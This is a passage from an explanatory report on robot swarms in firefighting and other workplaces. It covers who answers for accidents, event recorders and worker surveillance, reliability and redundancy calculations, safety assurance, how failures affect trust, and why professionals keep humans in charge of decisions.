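| Active responsibility | Someone aware, able and motivated to prevent the harm | Nobody had the job of checking doorways |

The gaps need different remedies. Event recorders can do much to close both accountability gaps, because the three logs provide an explanation that the officer and the fire service can pass on. The recorders can't make anyone culpable, and they help with prevention only if someone has the job of reading the logs and acting on them.

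### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, people often find someone to blame anyway. M. C. Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for a failure largely outside their control. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs blame that might otherwise fall on the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish's 2019 paper examined accidents in aviation, the nuclear industry and self-driving cars.

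A log can protect the nearest person from blame. In the staged accident, the power data showed that Paul had not made the mistake his manager suspected. But a log can also make that person look guilty unfairly. Longo describes a system in which a drone assigns an injured person to a category and an operator approves the assignment. If the log records the approval but not how uncertain the category was, the operator will look responsible for a mistake she had no means of spotting.

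Something similar could happen after the blocked exit. Suppose the officer tapped "approve" at 10:41 to send the robots in through the east door. Investigators would find her name and approval in the log within minutes, but they might need weeks to find out who set the heat limit, if they thought to ask. The evidence would then point to her mainly because her decision was the easiest to log.

Investigators could avoid this if the system also stored what her tablet displayed when she approved the plan, which version of the robots' settings was in use, and who had authorised that version. Longo recommends recording the reasons available to operators at the time as well as the outcomes. He also wants reviews to distinguish overload or lack of competence from culpable violations and from reasonable disagreement about the rules. An officer who missed a warning while handling three radio calls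 needs a different response from one who ignored an instruction to keep the exits clear.

### Does fixing roles in advance close the gap?

One reply to the gap arguments is that responsibility disappears only if organisations fail to decide beforehand who answers for what. Work has long involved many people who each control only part of the result. Longo cites M. A. C. Ekelhof's research on military targeting, which found that no single person has full control even when the weapons aren't autonomous.

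The reply works well for the blocked exit if nobody tested the robots in doorways. Suppose a contract made the company that set up the swarm responsible for checking how the rules worked together in buildings. The company could hardly claim that a blocked exit was unimaginable, because Winfield and colleagues warned in a 2025 paper that courier robots might gather at places such as hospital entrances, and advised designers to prevent this. It is fair to blame the company because it failed to do a job it had accepted.

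But suppose the company did test the swarm, in 1,000 simulated searches with realistic doors, and that the robots block an exit in one of every 2,000 searches on average. There is about a 61% chance that the tests revealed no blockage, so the company could have been careful and still missed the problem. The contract would determine who must explain the accident and change the rules before the next fire, but it wouldn't make anyone guilty.

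This remaining gap seems tolerable. Brakes and lifts also occasionally fail when nobody has been careless, and product liability law can make a company pay without proof of carelessness. A family may reasonably want an explanation, compensation and a safer system even if nobody deserves punishment. Their complaint would be much stronger if the fire service could offer none of these.

The reply fails when an organisation assigns someone a duty without the means to carry it out. For example, the fire service's procedures could require the officer to keep all exits clear of robots. If her tablet shows only that 46 robots are working on the third floor, she would be blamed for a blocked exit without having had the means to keep it clear. Longo's principle that responsibility should match a person's actual ability and authority rules this out.

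### Dividing responsibility among maker, integrator, employer and operator

Longo illustrates the principle with a table of duties for interface engineers, operators, mission commanders and the organisation. Workplaces that buy robots usually need a slightly different division, because an integrator, the company that combines and configures the robots for a particular site, often stands between the maker and the employer. For the blocked exit, the division might be as follows:

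| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for | Evidence it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | The robots and their basic rules | Whether it tested the rules and disclosed their limits | Design records, test results, software versions |
| Integrator | Settings, number of robots, displays | How the rules work together in real buildings | History of settings, simulations, site tests |
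| Employer | Purchase, procedures, training, staffing | Sending robots and people through the same exit | Procedures, training records, earlier near misses |
| Operator | Deployment and intervention at the fire | Reacting to warnings that she had the time and means to act on | Commands, and what the tablet displayed |

The integrator's row is probably the most important for a swarm. The robots may block an exit if nobody is responsible for how the rules combine, even when the maker and the employer each do their part well. A fire service that buys robots directly and chooses its own settings takes on the integrator's duties, perhaps without noticing.

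The parties also need someone, preferably an outsider, to judge whether they have done their jobs. The 2025 governance paper proposes a board for each swarm, with an independent chair, representatives of the people affected and the leader of the operating team. The board could order changes, and after a serious accident it would appoint independent investigators. It would watch the swarm closely during a probationary period and less closely afterwards. A board with these powers would clearly be better than letting the maker investigate itself. A small volunteer fire department could hardly run one alone, but several departments that use the same swarm might share one.

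### When safety logs record workers

A log that can clear an operator of blame can also be used against her. The draft standard provides for recording camera images, audio clips and the text of spoken commands. A swarm's log might show how long each officer took to answer a warning, how often she overruled the robots and where her colleagues were standing. An employer could use these data to rank staff, even if it introduced the recorder for safety. Hospital workers have already reported feeling watched by robots, and learning that the robots also keep records would be unlikely to reassure them.

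Longo expects the problem to grow if systems monitor their operators. Researchers, including those in the Dutch project for which he wrote his report, are exploring whether a swarm could take over tasks when measurements such as brain activity, heart rate or eye movements suggest that its operator is overloaded. An employer could later use the same measurements to make decisions about promotion or discipline. Consent offers limited protection, because employees find it difficult to refuse an employer's request. Longo presents this as a foreseeable risk and does not claim that it has happened to swarm operators.

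Surveillance could also make the robots less safe. If an officer knows that every override counts against her, she may approve suggestions she would otherwise question. Colleagues may stop reporting near misses, such as a robot blocking a door for ten seconds when nobody needed it. Safety-critical industries try to avoid this by keeping the team that investigates incidents separate from line management. According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, the information collected after a major aviation accident may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims.

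This separation encourages people to speak openly, but it could leave the casualty's family without the evidence they need for a claim. One possible solution is to keep staff interviews confidential but let a court see the robots' technical records. The court would then see the record of the officer's approval but not her account of why she approved the plan, so it would be even more important to store what was on her screen.

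Employers could also collect less data, but investigators will often want more. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, planned a mock accident with a home-help robot and expected to record video, voices and the robot's assessment of its user's condition. They did not settle how much of people's interaction with a robot a recorder should capture. For firefighting drones, the 2025 governance paper recommends both a black box and the immediate deletion of images irrelevant to the fire. These aims can conflict, because an image of a clear doorway at 10:44 can seem irrelevant at the time but later help investigators establish when the robots blocked it.

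Overwriting recordings makes investigations harder, but it also leaves managers no archive to search for slow workers. A recorder could overwrite images after an hour unless an accident or a reported near miss locks the last hour's data. Investigators would then still have the images from before the accident. The employer and its staff would need to agree beforehand on who can trigger the lock and who holds the key to the data, because a manager who could lock and open recordings at will could still build an archive.

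## How reliable and maintainable must the robots be, and what does a failure do to trust?

Event recorders help after an accident, but a fire service also wants to know beforehand how often its robots will fail and how much work it will take to keep them ready. Engineers distinguish three properties. Reliability is the probability that a robot or group of robots works as intended for a stated time. Availability is the share of time a robot is fit for use. Maintainability is how quickly staff can check a robot, repair it and return it to use, and how much skill this takes.

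Availability depends on how long a robot runs between failures and how long a repair takes:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean repair time)

A robot that runs for 90 hours between failures and needs ten hours of repair is available 90% of the time, as is one that runs for nine hours and needs one hour of repair. But a crew on a two-hour job would much rather have the first robot. If failures are equally likely at any moment, the first has about a 2% chance of failing during the job, compared with 20% for the second.

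### How many robots have to work

A swarm seldom needs every one of its robots. Engineers call a group that works as long as at least k of its n members work a k-out-of-n system. If each robot is ready with probability A, independently of the others, the chance that exactly i of them are ready is

C(n, i) × A^i × (1 − A)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from n. Adding up this expression for every i from k to n gives the chance that at least k are ready.

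Suppose a crew needs eight robots and owns ten, each available 90% of the time. There is a 93% chance that at least eight are ready (35% for all ten, 39% for exactly nine and 19% for exactly eight).

The same ten robots would do badly at a job that needs all of them. If they stand in a line from the front door to the third floor to relay radio messages, and each can reach only its neighbours, one dead robot breaks the link. The crew therefore has only a 35% chance of a working link. So a single reliability figure for a swarm means little unless the supplier states which job it refers to.

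Buyers can use the formula to calculate how many spares they need. For example, a fire service would have to own 62 of these robots to have 50 ready 99% of the time.

The formula also gives the reliability of a group over time, if A is replaced by e^(−t/m), the probability that a robot with a mean time between failures of m is still running after time t. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, applied it to ten robots that could do their job only if at least five were working. They assumed a mean time between failures of eight hours, which Carlson and colleagues had found by following 13 robots from three manufacturers for two years. Carlson's figure dates from 2003 and is no guide to the robots on sale today, but it shows how redundancy wears off:

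| Time without repairs | One robot still works | At least five of ten still work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 81% | Over 99% |
| 4 hours | 61% | 84% |
| 8 hours | 37% | 29% |

The group is far more dependable than a single robot on a short mission, but less dependable after eight hours, because by then more than half of the robots have usually failed.

### The work of keeping them ready

Each additional robot adds repair work. If 100 robots each fail once in 100 hours of operation, the group averages one failure an hour. If each repair takes a technician two hours, each robot is available 98% of the time, but repairs occupy two technicians full time.

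A fire service runs its robots much less than a warehouse does, so it would have fewer breakdowns. But robots can also fail in storage, for example when a battery no longer holds its charge, and nobody will find out without checking. At two minutes per robot, a weekly check of 62 robots takes about two hours. The fire staff in the 2020 study wanted as few checks as possible, so the robots would need to test themselves in their crate and alert staff only when one needs attention.

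Charging can matter more than breakdowns. If a robot runs for one hour and then charges for two, a warehouse needs 150 robots to keep 50 at work around the clock, even if none ever breaks down. The availability formula doesn't include charging, and a supplier's repair time may also leave out the wait for a spare part. A robot that runs for ten months and then waits three months for a new motor is available only 77% of the time, even if a technician can fit the motor in ten minutes. Space industry representatives told Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues that crews have to order supplies many months ahead, so a swarm on a space station would need its spares on board from the start.

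Retrieving a broken robot is a separate job from repairing it. The large retailer would care most about how fast someone could move the robot, because it could block access to stock. If moving it takes ten minutes and there is a spare, the repair can wait until the next day.

Staff also need the skills to maintain the robots. The museum's volunteers struggled with computers. The museum could pay for a maintenance contract, but its repair time would then depend on how soon the technician arrived.

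### Why robots in a swarm don't fail independently

We have assumed so far that robots fail independently of one another. In practice, a faulty software update or a power cut at the charging rack can disable all of them at once. Suppose a crew needs 40 of its 50 robots. With independent failures and 90% availability, it will have enough 99% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that something disables the whole group, that figure falls to 94%, and adding more robots of the same kind cannot raise it above 95%.

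Robots in a swarm can also hinder each other. Bjerknes and Winfield showed this with ten small robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the beacon was. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots shaded by others did, and this difference moved the group towards the beacon. The effect required at least five robots.

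The researchers then made some of the robots fail on purpose. When a robot lost all power, the others simply went around it. A robot whose motors had stopped but whose signals still worked caused much more trouble, because the others still treated it as a member of the group and kept turning back towards it, so it anchored them.

| Failure | Mean time until the group got clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 seconds |
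| One robot without power | 387 seconds |
| Two robots without power | 453 seconds |
| One robot with failed motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with failed motors only | 1,279 seconds, but the group reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

The times varied a lot between runs, and there were only ten runs of each kind, so the extra minute with one dead robot could be chance. The eight-minute difference between a dead robot and a partly failed one is much too large to be chance. Winfield and Nembrini had already found that partial failures were worse than total ones, according to the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018).

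Bjerknes and Winfield then calculated how failures would affect larger groups. Larger groups are wider and move more slowly, so the time they need to get clear of a failed robot increases by about 88 seconds for each robot in the group. A group of 40 would need almost an hour. If each robot fails every eight hours on average, between four and five more will fail during that hour. They assumed that a group can cope with failures in up to 10% of its robots, which is four out of 40, so this group has only about an even chance of getting clear. With 24 hours between failures, the group could grow from 20 to 70 robots and still have a 90% chance.

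These numbers are specific to this swarm. The 10% limit comes from trials with ten robots, and the model assumes every failure is the worst kind. Bjerknes and Winfield expect similar problems in any swarm that depends on teamwork, but not in one whose robots could each do the job alone. A chain of radio relays would depend on teamwork, but fifty robots searching separate rooms mostly would not.

More recent work confirms that a swarm's tolerance for failure depends on what breaks. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) gives an example of 25 delivery robots that could tolerate three robots that couldn't communicate and two that couldn't pick anything up, but not even one that picked up items it couldn't deliver. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) describes groups of up to 20 robots in which motor failures badly slowed the affected robots but hardly affected the others in open spaces. Robots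 that broke down outside a narrow corridor even helped, by reducing the traffic inside it. Failures did harm the group when too few working robots were left or when other robots depended on a failed one.

Designers can also build swarms that recover better. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), a group of real robots replaced a member that had failed permanently, and others reorganised and continued their mission after losing several robots that they couldn't replace. The anchor effect isn't inevitable, but having no central controller doesn't guarantee that a swarm will avoid it.

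Detecting that a robot has failed is often the hard part. A robot could compare its own speed with that of its neighbours to identify which ones have stopped, but Shefi et al. point out that robots' estimates of their own movement are very error-prone. They add that some swarms deliberately use cheap robots, which fail more often. A simple safeguard might be for a robot to stop signalling when it detects that its motors are running but it isn't moving, since this would turn a partial failure into a less harmful total one.

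### Testing emergent behaviour

A swarm can also fail when every robot is working properly, as the three robots at the east exit did. Developers could never predict this from repair records, so they have to test how the robots behave as a group.

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, used several methods to test a swarm that moved racks in a cloakroom. Five robots searched a small arena for three racks and took them to a delivery area. One requirement was that no robot ever enter a zone in front of the fire exit.

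The researchers ran a simple simulation 1,000 times and a more realistic one, with friction and noisy sensors, ten times. They also used model checking, a form of formal verification in which software checks every state a mathematical model can reach for any that break a rule. They then ran five trials with real robots, each lasting a little over three minutes.

All of the methods showed robots entering the forbidden zone. This is to be expected, because the robots wandered at random and had no rule about the exit, but it is useful to know before an emergency. The researchers suggest putting a radio beacon at the exit and programming the robots to avoid it. They would then have to repeat the tests.

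The methods agreed less well on how bad the problem was. A robot was in the forbidden zone for an average of 73 seconds per trial in reality and 46 seconds in the realistic simulation. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 44 seconds in reality and 11 in the simulation. Some of the difference may be chance, since there were so few trials, but the researchers said that running enough real trials to find out would cost too much.

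Formal verification can't correct such errors, because it proves things only about the model. Here the model used data from the simulations, so if the simulated robots spent too little time near the exit, the robots in the model did too.

The model also has to leave out some details to remain manageable. Each robot in the cloakroom could be in one of six states, such as searching or avoiding an obstacle. Fifty robots have 6^50 possible combinations of states, far too many for any computer to examine. If the model records only how many robots are in each state, about 3.5 million combinations remain, which a computer can handle. But then the model no longer shows which robot is doing what, and the researchers had to add information about the exit separately. The 2018 survey also mentions that a proof for n robots may not hold for one more or one fewer, which matters to a fire service that could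 lose robots during a job.

Field trials avoid the errors of a model, but they are slow and cover only the situations tested. Even if five trials go perfectly, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that a swarm blocks an exit in fewer than one search in 1,000, developers would need about 3,000 searches in a row without a blockage. The result would hold only for buildings and crews like those in the trials.

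Robots can also check some things while they work, which engineers call runtime verification. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports 140 outdoor flights in six deployments of a drone swarm. The drones calculated which positions they could soon reach, to make sure they wouldn't collide. Many earlier methods had been tried only in simulations or indoors, with precise tracking cameras and a local wireless network. Delays matter more outdoors. If a message is half a second old, a drone flying at five metres a second may be 2.5 metres from the position it reported, so the others have to leave it more room. These checks can prevent a collision that nobody foresaw during testing, but they don't show whether the swarm has searched every room.

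### Assurance cases and AERoS

Since every method leaves something out, developers of safety-critical systems often write an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method designed for machine learning so that developers can write such cases for robot swarms. Its six stages are setting the scope, writing safety requirements, planning the data, designing the group behaviour, verifying it, and deploying it. Developers can return to an earlier stage whenever they discover a problem.

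The requirements apply to the group as a whole, even when some robots are faulty. In the cloakroom, fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still for more than ten seconds outside the delivery area. The robots must slow to 0.25 metres a second within three metres of a visitor, but may go at 0.5 metres a second near a trained worker. A trained person must monitor between five and 20 robots at a time, so a swarm of 50 would need at least three people, which few fire crews could spare.

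A requirement can be numerically precise but untestable. For example, one requirement is that a robot swarm must have less than one hard collision a day, and that this rate must rise by less than 0.1% if communication fails completely in a tenth of the robots. At one collision a day, real robots would have to run for about a million days before random variation fell to 0.1%. A simulation could cover that many days, but nobody could check the result against real robots.

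The cloakroom swarm is also required to operate only where people carry devices that share their location with the robots. The researchers tested every other requirement on their list in simulation, but not this one. It would rule out using the swarm to search for casualties, who are unlikely to carry such a device. Whether a swarm that is safe in one workplace would be safe in another often depends on requirements like this one.

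Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that tests will always differ from everyday use, and ask developers to log the errors they expect. The researchers haven't yet shown the whole process on a complete example, so AERoS gives developers a sensible list of things to prove but no evidence that anyone has proved them for a working swarm.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a way to make evidence easier to assemble by feeding the results of formal verification directly into an assurance case. One of its four examples is an underwater vehicle whose software had to be free of deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. The method should prevent developers from forgetting a requirement they have written down, but it can't reveal one they never thought of. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes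 open problems that include getting from simulation to hardware for a robot that grasps space debris, and showing that autonomy is acceptable at all for nuclear inspection.

### Learned controllers are not ready for industry

The robots in these examples follow rules that an engineer can read. Many newer robots instead use a robotic foundation model, a general controller that learns from large and varied data. Developers can adapt it to new tasks with little effort. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 foundation models for handling objects against 149 criteria for industrial use. The criteria cover the models and what a factory needs around them, including safety, speed of response and cost.

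Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. They tended to do well in one or two areas and poorly in the rest. Kube and colleagues conclude that industry needs progress on safety and integration more than better scores on isolated benchmarks.

The assessment took 48,276 decisions. The researchers used a language model to help make them and compared its judgements with those of experts. They made the scoring conservative, so an assessed model may have lost points for something it could do but its developers didn't report. Still, a missing safety report is a good reason for an employer not to buy. The field is moving so fast that the researchers expect surveys to become outdated quickly.

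Learned controllers would also weaken redundancy, because fifty robots that run the same model may all mistake the same person under a blanket for furniture.

### What failures do to trust

In 2011, Peter Hancock and colleagues combined the results of many studies of trust between people and robots in a meta-analysis, and found that the robot's performance had the strongest association with trust. The surroundings had a moderate association, and there was little evidence that characteristics of the person mattered. This suggests that an employer who wants workers to trust a robot should spend money on making it perform well before spending money on persuasion.

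One participant in the 2020 fire study expected the first failure to lose a crew's support. If that is right, it matters a great deal what the crew counts as a failure. If fifty robots each fail once in 100 hours on average, there is a 39% chance that at least one will break down during a one-hour search, though the swarm may still find everyone. A crew that regards one broken robot as a failure of the whole swarm would probably give up on it within the first few jobs. After ten one-hour practice sessions with the swarm, a crew would have seen about five breakdowns and would know whether they matter.

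The timing of failures also matters. In 2013, Munjal Desai and colleagues asked people to report their trust while a robot was working, not only at the end. They found that early drops in reliability reduced trust, but that a questionnaire at the end of the run did not show this loss. An employer who surveys staff only at the end of a trial month could therefore miss a bad first week, when some staff may have decided to avoid the robot.

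### An apology from a robot

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, measured trust after each event in two tasks modelled on construction work. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen. In one task it brought them foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage and reported the number. The robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. When it later failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

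| Average trust (0–100) | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Before meeting the robot, the students rated their trust at 65.3. One success at delivering bricks raised it by 11 points, and one failure lowered it by almost 20. After the apology, the students regained 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

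The apology may not have caused the recovery. Every participant received it, so there was no group that saw only the failure and then answered the questions again. Some of the students may just have become less annoyed. The researchers report that the apology had no effect on trust among the five participants with the most positive attitudes towards robots and lowered it further among the five with the most negative, but groups of five are too small to rely on.

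In answers to individual questions, the students rated the robot about as friendly and communicative after the apology as before the failure, or even more so in the delivery task. Their ratings of its competence recovered only partly. They seem to have sensibly judged the robot's politeness separately from its competence.

The recovery was also of doubtful value. The robot had succeeded once and failed once, and nobody had repaired it. If it did fail half the time, the score of 57 after the failure might have been more accurate than the 65 after the apology. A construction company that programs its robots to apologise could lead workers to trust a faulty machine more than they should. It would be better for the robot to report what went wrong and what has changed since, for example, "The gripper slipped on wet bricks. A technician has replaced the pads, and it has since lifted 200 wet bricks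 without dropping any."

The participants were students with an average age of 27, and their walls were made of foam. On a building site, where a dropped brick can injure someone, a failure might reduce trust more, and an apology might restore less of it.

### One faulty drone among six

In a swarm, a single faulty robot can damage people's trust in the whole group. In *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, Pang and Liu (2020) showed 50 online volunteers videos of six simulated drones, one of which had a weak motor that made it slow and pushed it off course. Under the usual control method, each drone averaged its own movement with its neighbours' movements, so the fault spread and the group missed its target. Under the researchers' method, the drones gave less weight to neighbours that people would trust less. For example, if all six drones are in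 contact and the faulty one counts a tenth as much as the others, its share of the average falls from 17% to 2%.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the volunteers' trust averaged 1.94 with the usual method and 3.83 with the new one. In a second task, where the drones had to change course for a car accident, the averages were 2.18 and 4.08.

Pang and Liu describe this as repairing trust, but the volunteers watched separate videos, in random order, of swarms that flew badly and swarms that flew well, and trusted the ones that flew well. They didn't see a swarm fail and then recover. The study therefore shows how much one faulty drone can reduce trust in the group if the others follow it, but not how people feel about a swarm that has failed them before.

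Only 11% of the volunteers directly identified the faulty drone in the first task and 17% in the second, although another 51% and 41% noticed which part of the group was behaving oddly. The volunteers still rated the job as fairly easy. Their difficulty identifying the faulty drone is a problem for the control method, which relies on people's trust in individual robots to decide which ones the others should ignore. A crew that loses trust in a swarm may also not know what to ask the technician to fix.

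### Following a robot that has failed

Failures can reduce trust, but Paul Robinette and colleagues found in 2016 that people may follow a robot in an emergency even after it has failed. In their experiment, a robot guided each of 26 participants to a room, and did so badly for half of them. A few minutes later, a fire alarm sounded and artificial smoke filled the corridor. All 26 followed the robot's directions, including those it had guided badly.

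This seems to contradict the firefighter who expected crews to give up on a robot after one failure. The difference may be partly that Robinette's participants were not firefighters and had no practice in leaving a burning building. They may also have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in real danger, or that a robot present in a fire must be meant for fires. Someone in a smoky corridor with no better idea may also follow a robot they would rate very poorly on a questionnaire.

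An employer can't count on people to protect themselves from a faulty robot just because they have seen it fail. The danger may be greatest for visitors and new staff, who know least about the building and the machine. If an evacuation robot gets lost during a drill, someone should take it out of service until it has passed a new test. Only warning staff would leave people to decide whether to follow the robot while they are escaping a fire.

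## Why do professionals want a person to make the decisions?

Professionals usually want a person to make the important decisions, and they act on this preference as well as stating it. In *Usage of Autonomy Features in USAR Human-Robot Teams*, Larochelle, Kruijff and van Diggelen (2013) gave firefighters a semi-autonomous ground robot and a remote-controlled flying one for 40-minute search missions at a training site. The firefighters drove three times more by hand than with any level of autonomy.

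Professionals may want a person to make the decisions for at least six reasons. A person may know something the robot doesn't, or foresee a side effect that nobody programmed the robot to avoid. Someone may have to answer for the outcome. People may also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a colleague's, like having some control for its own sake, or want to protect their skill and standing. It is useful to separate these reasons because a better robot would address only some of them.

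### Would people still want a human if the robot were just as good?

Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues don't report asking their participants this, but Takayama, Ju and Nass (2008) asked the public in an older survey, *Beyond Dirty, Dangerous and Dull*. They recruited 250 people online and showed each of them 28 random jobs from a US government database of 812 occupations. For fire inspectors, for example, they first asked whether robots or people would be more capable, then which the respondent would be more comfortable with if both were equally capable.

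Respondents favoured people for work that requires artistry, evaluation, judgement and diplomacy, and robots for work that requires memory, keen perception and service to others. Ratings did not differ significantly between the two questions, although the researchers had expected them to.

People may want a human inspector for reasons unrelated to ability, since their answers hardly changed when they were told to assume that a robot was equally able. Or they may not really have been able to imagine such a robot, and so repeated their first answer. The survey can't show which explanation is right. Its statistical model also explained only 6% of the variation in the ratings, so it is a weak guide to any particular job.

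### What the person knows and the robot doesn't

Emergency crews learn much of what they know by talking to people at the scene. A neighbour may tell an officer that the family on the third floor is away, for example, which no heat sensor can detect. *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Betta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 first responders in eight countries. Sixteen said they learn about a situation by talking to others at the scene, and 16 said they do so by exploring it in person.

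Better robots could close some of this gap. Engineers could fit a bridge robot with a hammer and a microphone, and load the records of earlier inspections so it can detect whether a crack has grown. But someone still has to give the robot the neighbour's message and decide what to do if another neighbour contradicts it.

*Remote Control of Mobile Robots for Emergencies* (Schilling and Driewer, 2005) describes a system in which rescuers, robots and a remote operator shared a map that only the operator could change. Robots and rescuers sent messages suggesting changes, and the operator accepted or rejected them. The design drew on about 21 replies to questionnaires sent to rescue organisations, and on follow-up interviews. Schilling and Driewer thought rescuers would be too stressed to update the map themselves, and that the operator would lose track if the robots did it. They acknowledge that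 having the operator approve every change gave her more work, but it let her deal with contradictory reports.

The paper also calls remote control with some autonomous functions more realistic than full autonomy. That judgement was about the robots of 2005 and doesn't imply that a person should always decide.

A person can be a useful check without being better than the machine on average. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that people who choose between forecasting methods don't always pick the best one but are often good at avoiding the worst. Similarly, an officer might be no better than a robot swarm at choosing which floor to search first, but she would notice if it was about to search the wrong building.

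### Side effects that nobody specified

The firefighters worried that a robot instructed to let smoke out would open a window and feed the fire with oxygen. The robot would be doing what its designers asked, but they would not have told it how oxygen affects a fire.

Designers can add a rule about windows once they have thought of it, but the effect of opening one also depends on the stairwell door, the wind, the sprinklers and where the crew is standing. Twenty such conditions, each either true or false, can combine in more than a million ways. A firefighter works out the consequences from a rough understanding of how fire behaves, rather than memorising every combination. A robot with a good enough model of fire could do the same, so in principle this reason for wanting a person to decide weakens as robots improve. It may still be one of the last to disappear, because developers can't easily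 test for side effects they haven't imagined.

Asking a person to approve a robot's action helps only if she can foresee the action's side effects from what she is shown. The message "Open window in room 12?" is little help to an officer outside the building who can't tell whether the door to room 12 is open.

This may also explain why emergency workers tolerate poor information from a robot but not poor decisions. Ruan and colleagues asked how accurate a robot's "semantic information" (labels such as "victim" or "blocked exit", rather than raw pictures) must be. The 20 respondents who gave a figure would, on average, find the information useful at 67.8% accuracy and trust it at 74.6%. They would therefore trust information that is wrong about a quarter of the time, whereas one firefighter in the 2020 study thought a single failure would lose the crew's support.

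The respondents mostly viewed robots favourably, which may explain some of the difference. But a crew can also check a wrong label before acting on it, whereas it can't undo letting oxygen in through a window. Another respondent would have accepted any level of accuracy as long as the crew knew how reliable the information was.

### What a check is worth

If people want a human decision because it prevents errors, an employer can estimate whether it is worth the trouble. A check pays when

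probability of an error × chance that the person catches it × loss from the error > cost of the check

As an illustration, suppose a robot makes the wrong decision in 0.5% of cases, and a person checking its decisions catches 60% of the errors. If the robot is moving museum pieces and an error costs £50,000, each check is worth 0.005 × 0.6 × £50,000 = £150. If it is sorting coats in a charity shop and an error costs £5, each check is worth 1.5 pence. A check that takes two minutes of a worker's time at £30 an hour costs £1.

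| | Charity shop coat | Museum piece |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an error | £5 | £50,000 |
| Value of a check | 1.5 pence | £150 |
| Value if the robot makes a tenth as many errors | 0.15 pence | £15 |
| Cost of a check | £1 | £1 |

At these error and detection rates, a £1 check is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about £333. The museum's robot would have to become 150 times more reliable before checking it was no longer worthwhile. So people in different jobs can reasonably disagree about human control even if they have the same robot and feel the same about it.

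The formula leaves out the harm a check can do. If the person overrules 1% of the robot's correct decisions, and each such mistake costs £5,000, the museum loses almost £50 per check, and the value of a check falls from £150 to about £100. During a fire, the delay may matter more than the cost of the officer's time, because a two-minute wait for approval could be worse than a slightly wrong choice of room.

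The 60% is also optimistic if one person has too much to check. An officer who must approve 60 actions an hour, at two minutes each, has two hours of work to do in one. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), a report on a field exercise, found that the demands on the operator's attention were the main cause of poor performance. It recommends variable autonomy, in which the level of human control can change during a mission. A crew could then check only the decisions where an error would do the most harm. According to the report, variable autonomy should also make robots more acceptable to emergency services, which are often sceptical of autonomous systems.

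### Someone to answer for the outcome

The fire service participant who imagined the headlines after a robot's failure was thinking about public reaction rather than average losses. In the formula, losing a building is equally bad whoever made the decision. For a fire service, it may be worse if no person did, because the public will ask who decided and the service will have nobody to name.

Better robots would make this happen less often, but the service would still have no answer when it did. A service could provide one without approving every action if a named officer set the limits beforehand, such as "search any room, but don't open windows", and answered for them. The responsibility gaps at the blocked exit arose because nobody had the job of checking doorways, and having an officer approve every robot's actions wouldn't have closed them.

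Some decisions also seem to need a person because they are moral ones. If the swarm finds two casualties and the crew can carry only one at a time, someone has to choose who goes first. In 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published nine studies of how people feel about machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. People disliked the idea even when the decision turned out well, partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray tried several remedies, including limiting the machine to giving advice, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

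This matches the Swiss firefighters' objection that a drone lacks empathy, which making the drone more accurate wouldn't resolve. But Bigman and Gray's participants were not professionals choosing between casualties, and an experienced crew might care more about which method saves more people.

Making the decisions is also a burden. The first responders surveyed by Ruan and colleagues listed high responsibility and fear of error among the causes of their fatigue and mental overload, along with 24-hour shifts and heat stress. Some of them might be glad to hand over decisions if they didn't have to answer for the results.

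### Do people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly?

Professionals often want a person to make the decisions. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many then chose the human even though they had seen the algorithm do better. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites Renier and colleagues (2021), who found that people lose trust in algorithms faster regardless of how serious the error is.

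Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm that people know to be imperfect, even if it beats the alternative. One explanation, which Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1986, is that people think an algorithm is bound to make errors but a person could get everything right. People may also doubt that an algorithm learns from its mistakes.

This doubt is sometimes justified with robots. If a firefighter misreads a thermal image, her colleagues may still read theirs correctly. If a robot misreads one, other robots with the same software will probably do so too, and will keep doing so until somebody changes the software. A crew may therefore be right to react more strongly to a robot's error than to a colleague's. That reaction was less justified in the 2015 experiments, because the participants had seen how well the algorithm performed overall.

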